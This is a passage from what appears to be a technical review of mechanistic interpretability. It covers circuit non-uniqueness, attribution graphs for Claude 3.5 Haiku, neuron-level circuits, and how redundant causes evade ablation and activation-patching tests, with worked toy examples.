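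This negative result is convincing only if the tests can detect real differences. The study therefore included a check on ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same circuit tests distinguished the rules in all six. On average, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

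The Pythia experiments didn't test for specialisation at particular word positions or in features within a component. They also replaced missing information with values from altered prompts, whereas the sheaf experiments replaced it with zero. The Pythia experiments show that low edge overlap is poor evidence that the mechanisms differ, but they don't show that the IOI sheaves all implement the same mechanism.

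The attribution method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the task does. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two gradient-based methods to rank each model's attention heads and MLPs. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks shared 56%.

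Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the model's output can also make them more alike. Chen and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask. When they rewarded only the correct answer to the IOI task, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they required the circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, this rose to 34%. They attribute the increase to edges that support the rest of the output instead of the task. But the result also fits the finding from small networks that stricter requirements leave fewer candidate explanations. Some of the IOI circuits were interchangeable only because the test checked which of two names scored higher and ignored the rest of the output.

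### The subset-sum argument

To explain why searches find so many circuits, Chen and colleagues propose that a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap because its computation is spread across many partly redundant connections. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis and support it with a theorem based on counting.

The proof treats each edge i as adding a fixed list of numbers, sᵢ, to the model's scores on a set of test sentences. A circuit C then contributes the sum

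S(C) = Σ sᵢ, over the edges i in C.

If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same sum. Suppose the model has E edges, a circuit contains k of them, and no edge changes any score by more than B. Divide the range of each score into intervals of width δ. If there are D scores in total, the number of possible combinations of intervals is at most

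K = (⌈2kB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of circuits is E! / (k!(E − k)!). If this exceeds K, two circuits must fall into the same combination, and their sums differ by at most δ on every score. If it exceeds K by a large enough factor, some such pair also has little overlap.

The last step uses the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next one. If the smallest margin is γ and a circuit changes every score by less than γ/2, the highest-scoring word stays the same.

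The counting argument is valid, but it only shows that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree on the wrong name. To connect the circuits to the full model, Chen and colleagues assume that every pruned version of the model keeps all its scores within δ of the original, with δ smaller than γ/2. Taken literally, this would make every circuit faithful, including the complements that performed near chance in their experiments. If the assumption covers only the two circuits, then they are assuming the faithfulness that the theorem is supposed to prove. The main theorem also assumes that two edge sets with matching contributions and little overlap exist, and relies on the counting argument to show that they do.

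Another assumption is that edges contribute almost independently, so their effects can be added. This may be reasonable for small changes to a model, but a sheaf removes about 97% of the model's edges, and each component's behavior depends on its inputs.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. In their proof, Chen and colleagues count one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even if we record only the scores of the two names, 78 sentences produce 156 scores, so K is at least 2¹⁵⁶. The guarantee therefore fails for any test with 78 or more sentences.

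The finer graph of 32,500 edges has far more subgraphs. But with 1,000 sentences and 1,000 edges per circuit, δ would still have to be about 250 times B, so two circuits could count as matching even if their scores were far apart.

K is only an upper limit, and real contributions may take up much less of the available range, so circuits may not be unique even when this condition fails. The experiments are better evidence for non-uniqueness than the theorem is.

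### Several causes or several compressions

Chen and colleagues distinguish their sheaves from backup heads, which become more important after damage to the model. In their view, several sheaves are already active when the model runs normally. If each sheaf were enough to produce the answer in the intact model, the answer would be overdetermined. Alternatively, the model may perform one dense computation, and each sheaf may be a compressed version of it that gets the same answers with fewer edges.

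Sheaves A and B can each complete the test sentences when everything else is set to zero, so more than one subgraph is sufficient under that condition. This does not show that either set of edges works as a unit in the intact model. The search chooses from 2^32,500 possible masks and is rewarded for correct answers, so it may find a combination that the model never uses by itself. The three-edge sheaf looks like such a case. Circuit searches can even find apparent explanations in networks with random weights.

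The complements are informative because they leave most of the model in place. Removing sheaf A removes only 96 of sheaf B's edges and leaves the other 1,193, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. If each sheaf were sufficient independently of the other, B should still perform the task after A is removed. Either the shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or B stops being sufficient when the rest of the model is present.

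The second possibility could arise even when two sheaves share no edges. Suppose, for example, that edge sets A and B each add 3 to the correct name's margin, the other edges subtract 4, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is positive.

| Edges present | Margin | Answer |
|---|---:|---|
| All | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | Correct |
| A alone | 3 | Correct |
| B alone | 3 | Correct |
| All except A | 3 − 4 = −1 | Wrong |
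| All except B | 3 − 4 = −1 | Wrong |

A and B would both pass as sheaves, since each works alone and the model fails without it. They resemble the inputs of an OR gate when tested in isolation, but those of an AND gate in the intact model, where it takes both to overcome the opposition from the other edges. The model computes one sum, and each sheaf includes only some of its terms. The example is plausible because GPT-2 does contain components that oppose the correct name.

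The completeness term makes the search even less likely to return two independent causes separately. If circuits A and B were each enough for the task in the intact model, removing A would leave B working, so the search would penalize selecting A alone. It would have to add edges from B until removing the selection broke both. The term is useful for finding all of a redundant mechanism, but sheaves that satisfy it are poor candidates for separate causes. Because the search trains the complement to fail, a complement accuracy near 50% doesn't independently confirm that the sheaf is complete.

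If a model fails after edges are removed, that also doesn't show that the edges were specific to the task. Li and Subramani built task circuits from the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. With one of their two ranking methods, these components made up a median of 89% of an example's circuit, so the circuits were consistent across examples. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

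If the same applies to edges, a sheaf's complement could fail because it has lost connections that the model needs for many tasks. One of the three core edges, from the input to the first MLP, could plausibly be such a connection. That edge could still be a cause of the answer "Mary", but it wouldn't be part of a mechanism specific to completing names.

On the present evidence, the low-overlap IOI sheaves are better understood as several compressions of one computation with a shared core than as several causes that are each sufficient in the intact model. The computation can still have more than one cause, as the partly redundant name movers and backup heads show. But the evidence for this redundancy comes from removing heads from the working model, and counting sheaves is no substitute for that test.

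The same kind of experiment could test A and B. A researcher would remove the 1,062 edges found only in A from the intact model, restore them and remove the 1,193 found only in B, and then remove both groups. If each group is a separate sufficient cause, the model should still succeed after either removal and fail only after both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise notes that only targeted ablation of several circuits could distinguish redundancy in the model from the mere existence of several small subgraphs. The test should record the margin between the two names as well as the accuracy, because a removal can erase most of the margin in favor of "Mary" without changing the model's answer.

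## Attribution graphs and the neurons behind a single answer

The circuits compared so far describe how a model handles a task across many sentences. An attribution graph instead shows how a model arrived at one answer to one prompt. The AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

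### Building a graph for one prompt

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons can be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with a much larger set of units called features. These features are internal components, unlike the input features discussed earlier. Only a tiny fraction are active at any one word, and many respond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6.

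If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where E(ℓ) is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with 0. The imitation of the MLP's output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), over all layers k up to and including ℓ,

where the D(k→ℓ) are further tables of learned weights. A feature can therefore contribute to its own layer and to every later one. Training rewards an accurate imitation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised error was 21.7%.

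Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they want to explain:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (how much attention each head gives each word), the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide, and the outputs of its MLPs.
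2. Build the replacement model with the attention patterns and normalisation numbers frozen at these recorded values.
3. At each layer and word, add back the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's imitation.

The differences added in step 3 appear in the graph as error nodes. They influence later nodes, but the graph does not show where they come from. The other nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs.

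The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only because the corrections force it to. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a curve around one point, because the two models agree on this prompt but may respond differently to changes.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If a source feature s has activation aₛ, and the fixed connections from s to a target feature t have a total weight of w, then the edge between them is

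A(s→t) = aₛ × w.

For example, a source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the target's input. A feature's incoming edges, including those from error nodes that represent whatever the transcoder misses, sum to its total input before the threshold. The edges into each feature therefore satisfy a local version of the completeness axiom.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and define the strength of a path as the product of its edges. If A is now the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of all lengths, is

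B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Because of the absolute values, a feature that opposes the answer can rank as highly as one that supports it.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are arbitrary, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them too.

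### How much of the computation a graph captures

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or words instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the words to the output through features alone.

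Suppose an output gets 3/4 of its input from one feature and 1/4 from an error node. The feature gets half of its own input from a word and half from another error node. The replacement score is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, or about 0.38. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 3/4:

(1 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/2) / (1 + 3/4) ≈ 0.64.

The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for each step that the features explain, even if an earlier step is missing.

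Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder on one prompt, which should end with "telephone". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths probably account for much of the difference in replacement scores, because error nodes can contribute at each additional step. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

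Pruning lowers the completeness score because the calculation treats removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning could remove a weaker second path to the same answer. Other researchers also define the scores differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, counts only features it has placed in groups, so its scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

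A graph can score highly and still leave out causes. The scores fall when error nodes contribute, but not when a cause acts through the frozen attention patterns or an inactive feature. The scores also can't be used to tell whether one path would have been enough without another.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

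A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues do this by changing a group of related features and measuring the effect on later features and the output. To change the answer noticeably, they often have to set the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. This is a stronger intervention than removing the features, so it can show that they influence the answer but not how much they contributed in the unmodified run.

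Some of the agreement between a graph and these tests is automatic. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, and attention stays frozen, inhibiting A is almost certain to change B as the graph predicts. The effect of B on later features and the output is a better test. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions of how a change would spread were reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate after several.

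### Two paths to 95

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph shows it computing the answer's approximate size and last digit in parallel. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path carries an estimate of intermediate precision. The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95, which lead to the answer.

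The graph contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, which lie between the features for the two numbers and those for their sum. One of these responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature that simply adds contributions from the two numbers can't detect a particular sum. Suppose the input to such a feature exceeded its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so their inputs add up to the same total. At least one of them must therefore also exceed the threshold, although neither pair sums to 5.

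Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths separately. Inhibiting the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the later features for a sum ending in 5 but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Inhibiting the features for the approximate sizes of the numbers suppressed the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

The answer 98 ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a last digit of 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

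The lookup feature has the same effect outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The two main paths both contribute to the answer. One gives an estimate near 92 and the other gives a last digit of 5. Neither identifies 95 alone, but together they do, since 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The answer is therefore not overdetermined, and an explanation that named only one path would leave out something the answer needed.

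### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it identifies Texas and then recalls the state's capital, while also using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

On the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. These combine with the Texas features to activate features that favour "Austin". The direct path leads from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

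Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something else.

Lindsey and colleagues then took features for California from a version of the prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step path, because changing only the intermediate step from Texas to California changed the answer to California's capital.

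The evidence about the direct path is weaker. Both paths begin with Dallas, so inhibiting the Dallas features affects both. In the California experiment, the Dallas features were still active, but the direct path did not keep "Austin" ahead of "Sacramento". But the California features were also promoting "Sacramento", so the experiment doesn't show what the direct path could do without that competition.

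To find out, a researcher could run the kind of test described earlier for two circuits, first inhibiting the Texas features without activating another state, then blocking only the direct path, and finally blocking both. An attribution graph can't replace this test because it shows how much each path contributes on the intact run, and two paths that are each sufficient can look the same there as two paths that are both needed.

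### What the graphs leave out

Because the graphs freeze attention, they show what information moves between words but not why a head attends to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", for which the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt", even though finding that match is the main step in solving the task.

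The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

By default, an attribution graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. Haiku has features that lead it to say that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model says which sport Michael Jordan plays, this suppression is part of the reason it answers at all, but the graph shows neither the suppressed features nor the effect that ran through them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin",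 an unknown person.

Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source.

The transcoder can hide a mechanism even when it produces no errors. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps into single features, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

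A later paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), addresses the gap in attention by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to attribution graphs. A head computes how much attention one word gives another by multiplying a list of numbers computed from the first word by a list computed from the second. If each list is a sum of contributions from features, the result is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at each word. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one pair could be a feature for the current word "Aunt" and a feature that marks "Sally" as following "Aunt". The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so these explanations can become much larger.

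The research group OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that builds graphs from these complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include attention units alongside the transcoder features. For each attention unit, they list the features and pairs of features that most affected where it attended. The examples include the Dallas prompt.

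### Circuits made of neurons

Using the model's own neurons avoids the transcoder's errors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use two changes to earlier methods to challenge the general assumption among researchers that this would require circuits too large to be useful.

Arora and colleagues' first change was to use the activations of an MLP's neurons before the MLP mixes them. Many comparisons had instead treated the numbers an MLP adds to the residual stream as neurons, though each of these numbers mixes the outputs of many neurons. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

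Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP. As in an attribution graph, RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the prompt, so the remaining computation is linear. It then multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output in this simplified model. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their tests. They used the simplified model only to rank neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

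The main test used pairs of sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Let m be the average difference in logits between the right and wrong verb forms. For a circuit C, they measured

faithfulness = [m(only C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing intact)]

completeness = [m(all except C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing intact)].

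A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the circuit performs the whole task by itself and the other neurons perform none of it. For the graph completeness score, by contrast, 1 is best. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons achieved near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness.

The low completeness value is evidence against a separate backup among the other neurons on this grammatical task, but it doesn't show whether some of the 200 neurons duplicate one another.

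Arora and colleagues also studied questions like the one about Dallas, using a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

### How much of a group is necessary

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 neurons related to the film. Removing them made the model answer "Simba" and reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was still 0.91. The experiment raises the question of how many of the 18 neurons in the group are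 necessary.

The experiment is good evidence that the group influenced the answer. But it doesn't show whether the model needed all 18 neurons, or whether changing a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz studied these questions in three smaller models, where he could test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons.

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify the main character, Simba, before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz calls this intermediate answer the bridge. He kept the questions that a model answered correctly, provided that the logit of the correct answer exceeded the logit of the bridge by a sufficient margin and the model could also answer each step separately.

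For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons whose activations he could patch from the simpler question about the main character. Six had the strongest measured effects, and the other six had the next strongest effects according to a gradient-based estimate. He then patched every subset at the last word of the prompt. An answer "flips" if patching lowers its margin over the bridge by more than the original margin, so that the bridge scores higher.

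| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped by each of two disjoint subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |

In Qwen, the full group of 12 neurons flipped 10 answers, and for 3 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone. The same was true for 7 of 10 answers in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. For these questions, it is correct to say that the group of 12 changes the answer, but that statement usually names more neurons than necessary and often omits that either of two separate subsets would be enough.

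Changing either of the two disjoint flipping subsets changes the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The subsets are therefore closer to the contrastive explanations described earlier, and are not two independent causes of "Scar".

Whether such subsets exist also depends on the margin. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. If the original margin is 2, patching any five neurons flips the answer, so there are two disjoint groups that can each flip it. If the margin is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so the size of the margin determines whether other neurons can entirely replace a group that flips the answer.

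Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 answers the full group flipped when the original margin was below 4, compared with 4 of 13 when it was 4 or higher. He presents this as an exploratory result because he chose the cut-off after seeing the data from Qwen. The 28 cases also include the same questions asked of different models, so they aren't independent observations.

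However, adding up effects can't explain all the disjoint subsets. Gemma had disjoint flipping subsets for five of the seven questions that all three models answered correctly. The full group's median effect across these questions was 1.80 times the original margin, so at most three of the seven effects were larger than that. In at least two of the five cases, therefore, two separate subsets each lowered the margin by more than its original value, while the whole group lowered it by less than twice that value. Either the effects of the two subsets overlapped, as with the inputs of OR, or other neurons in the group partly offset them.

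The effect may also come partly from general disruption. When the models answered questions incorrectly, they often gave the bridge as their answer, so damage to the second step alone might produce "Simba". Yavuz tested this by patching in activations from a different two-step question, which contained no information about the right bridge. This still lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%. Patching from the matching simpler question had a larger effect, and it both lowered the correct answer's score and raised the bridge's. The neurons therefore appear to carry some information about the question, but Yavuz does not claim that they specifically represent the bridge.

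These are pilot-scale results from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Choosing neurons partly by their individual effects could miss some that matter only in combination. Yavuz checked the disjoint subsets by comparing logits, not by having the model write an answer. He had the model write answers for only four subsets of four neurons, all from Qwen on the *Lion King* question. Each produced "Simba", but all four subsets had two neurons in common. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and his results do not show whether that group was larger than necessary.

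### Neurons that pass the usual checks

Yavuz's first study shows how a group of neurons can appear to explain an answer without containing information specific to that answer. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, he selected 12 neurons from two layers by their effects under zero ablation.

Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin between the two answers by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of ablating subsets of them almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The pattern held for reworded questions, and ablating the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model choose the right capital.

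Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, and the margin hardly changed. Each neuron's activation was almost the same on every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical difference of only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, but no detectable information specific to Paris.

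The neurons may still be causes of the answer relative to a baseline of zero. They could support something common to all the questions, such as choosing between two options. Swapping values between questions can't detect such a contribution, for the same reason that patching between prompts about France and Italy can't find the components that make the answer a city. The swap does show that, for these questions, the neurons don't explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.

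This group also had many apparent alternatives. For eight of the ten questions, Yavuz found disjoint subsets that each had at least half of the full group's effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive, so such subsets could exist simply because the total effect was divided among several neurons. They do not show that the model had several ways of identifying the capital, or even that any of these neurons helped identify it.

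## Tests for causes that an explanation has left out

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but most experiments change one component at a time. Mueller argues that such experiments are most likely to miss causes that have duplicates.

Suppose two neurons each add 8 to the input of a third. The third neuron's input is −4 without them, and its activation for an input of t is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The activation is 0.018 with neither neuron on, 0.982 with one on, and almost exactly 1 with both on. If both are on, removing only one lowers the activation by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.982. A researcher who removes only one at a time could easily conclude that neither matters.

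The duplicates don't need to have the same role on every input. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise the scores of country names. The two may be indistinguishable on a narrow set of questions, so he recommends testing on varied data. As indirect evidence that duplication is common, he notes that engineers can often prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.

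Mueller considers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many candidates. He replies that the missing causes may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep overlooking the same kinds. The second objection is that a network's values are continuous, so even a partial cause should have a measurable effect. He replies that the effect of one duplicate can still be very small, and that researchers then discard effects below their threshold, as they might with the drop of 0.018.

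Mueller's second reply works only if the combined effect levels off, and he concedes that it often doesn't. When several causes push a network towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so each is detectable by itself. He also acknowledges that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption.

Later results come closer to showing two causes that are each fully sufficient, but none is a clear case. GPT-2's name movers and backup heads overlap, but removing either group alone still did measurable damage. Removing any one edge of the three-edge sheaf barely changed the model's accuracy, and removing any two made it collapse, but accuracy can stay the same while the margin shrinks. In both cases, the overlap is strong enough to mislead a search based on single removals.

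A search can also miss a cause whose effect fades before it reaches the output. In an example that Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, where one feature that promotes the next number had no incoming connections. When he used that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, he found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. He therefore recommends keeping at least some causes that affect only intermediate steps.

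### Removing the cited words

When an explanation consists of words, a simple test is to delete those words and see whether the prediction changes. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages, called rationales, that support each answer. A rationale can justify an answer without including all the evidence, so for some datasets they had annotators mark all of it.

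A model may give the same answer as a person for different reasons, so they also measured whether it relied on a rationale. If m(x) is the probability the model gives its answer on the full text x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

A companion measure, sufficiency, compares m(x) with m(r), the probability when the model sees only the rationale. Applying both measures to small functions with every input on shows why neither is enough by itself. The majority function outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are on.

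| Function | Cited inputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap, m(x) − m(r) | Omitted cause |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| OR | x1 | 0 | 0 | x2 |
| AND | x1 | 1 | 1 | x2 |
| Majority of three | x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | x3 |

DeYoung and colleagues interpret a low comprehensiveness score as a sign that the rationale had little influence. That is wrong for OR, where x1 is sufficient and the score is 0 only because x2 is still there. When comprehensiveness is low, a small sufficiency gap suggests a leftover cause and a large gap suggests a poor rationale. For AND, comprehensiveness is perfect and only the sufficiency gap reveals the omission. For the majority function, the explanation passes both tests even though it leaves out x3.

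Deleting words also produces text that people wouldn't normally write. Removing "never fails" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting to impress". If the model's confidence drops, part of the drop may come from the broken sentence, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the rationale contained all the evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) adds that both scores depend on the model's properties. Even rationales written by people, the usual standard of comparison, may score badly.

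### Patching in both directions

Replacing activations with those from a similar prompt usually disturbs a model less than deleting them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching in both directions between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't.

In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted one. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the clean one. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Noising corresponds to removing an input, so it reveals both inputs of the AND function, while denoising corresponds to supplying an input, so it reveals both inputs of the OR function.

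Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising and denoising as symmetric. They describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are necessary. In denoising, restoring the neuron alone is enough, because its clean activation contains the results of every earlier step. An explanation based only on denoising would therefore omit the head.

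Patching in both directions can still miss causes. In the following cases, every input is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the researcher patches one input at a time.

| Function | Inputs found by noising | Inputs found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND of two inputs | Both | Neither |
| OR of two inputs | Neither | Both |
| Majority of three inputs | None | None |
| (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) | None | None |

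For the majority function, noising one input leaves the other two on, which is enough to keep the output on, while denoising one input turns on too few to change the output. In the four-input function, either pair is enough by itself, so noising one input has no effect, and denoising one input has no effect without its partner. All the inputs are causes, but patching them one at a time finds none of them, whether by noising or denoising.

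The corrupted prompt also determines what patching can find. In the name-completion task, changing every name helps to find all the components that process names, while changing only the repeated name tests whether the model detects the repetition. Results also depend on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, and damage can shrink that gap, which looks like a partial restoration.

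When no suitable pair of prompts exists, Mueller suggests a more general test that removes active components and injects high activations into inactive ones. A component counts as a cause if either change has the expected effect.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the two directions of patching into a way of classifying a circuit's edges. They describe the edges entering a component as forming an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compare the results:

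- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

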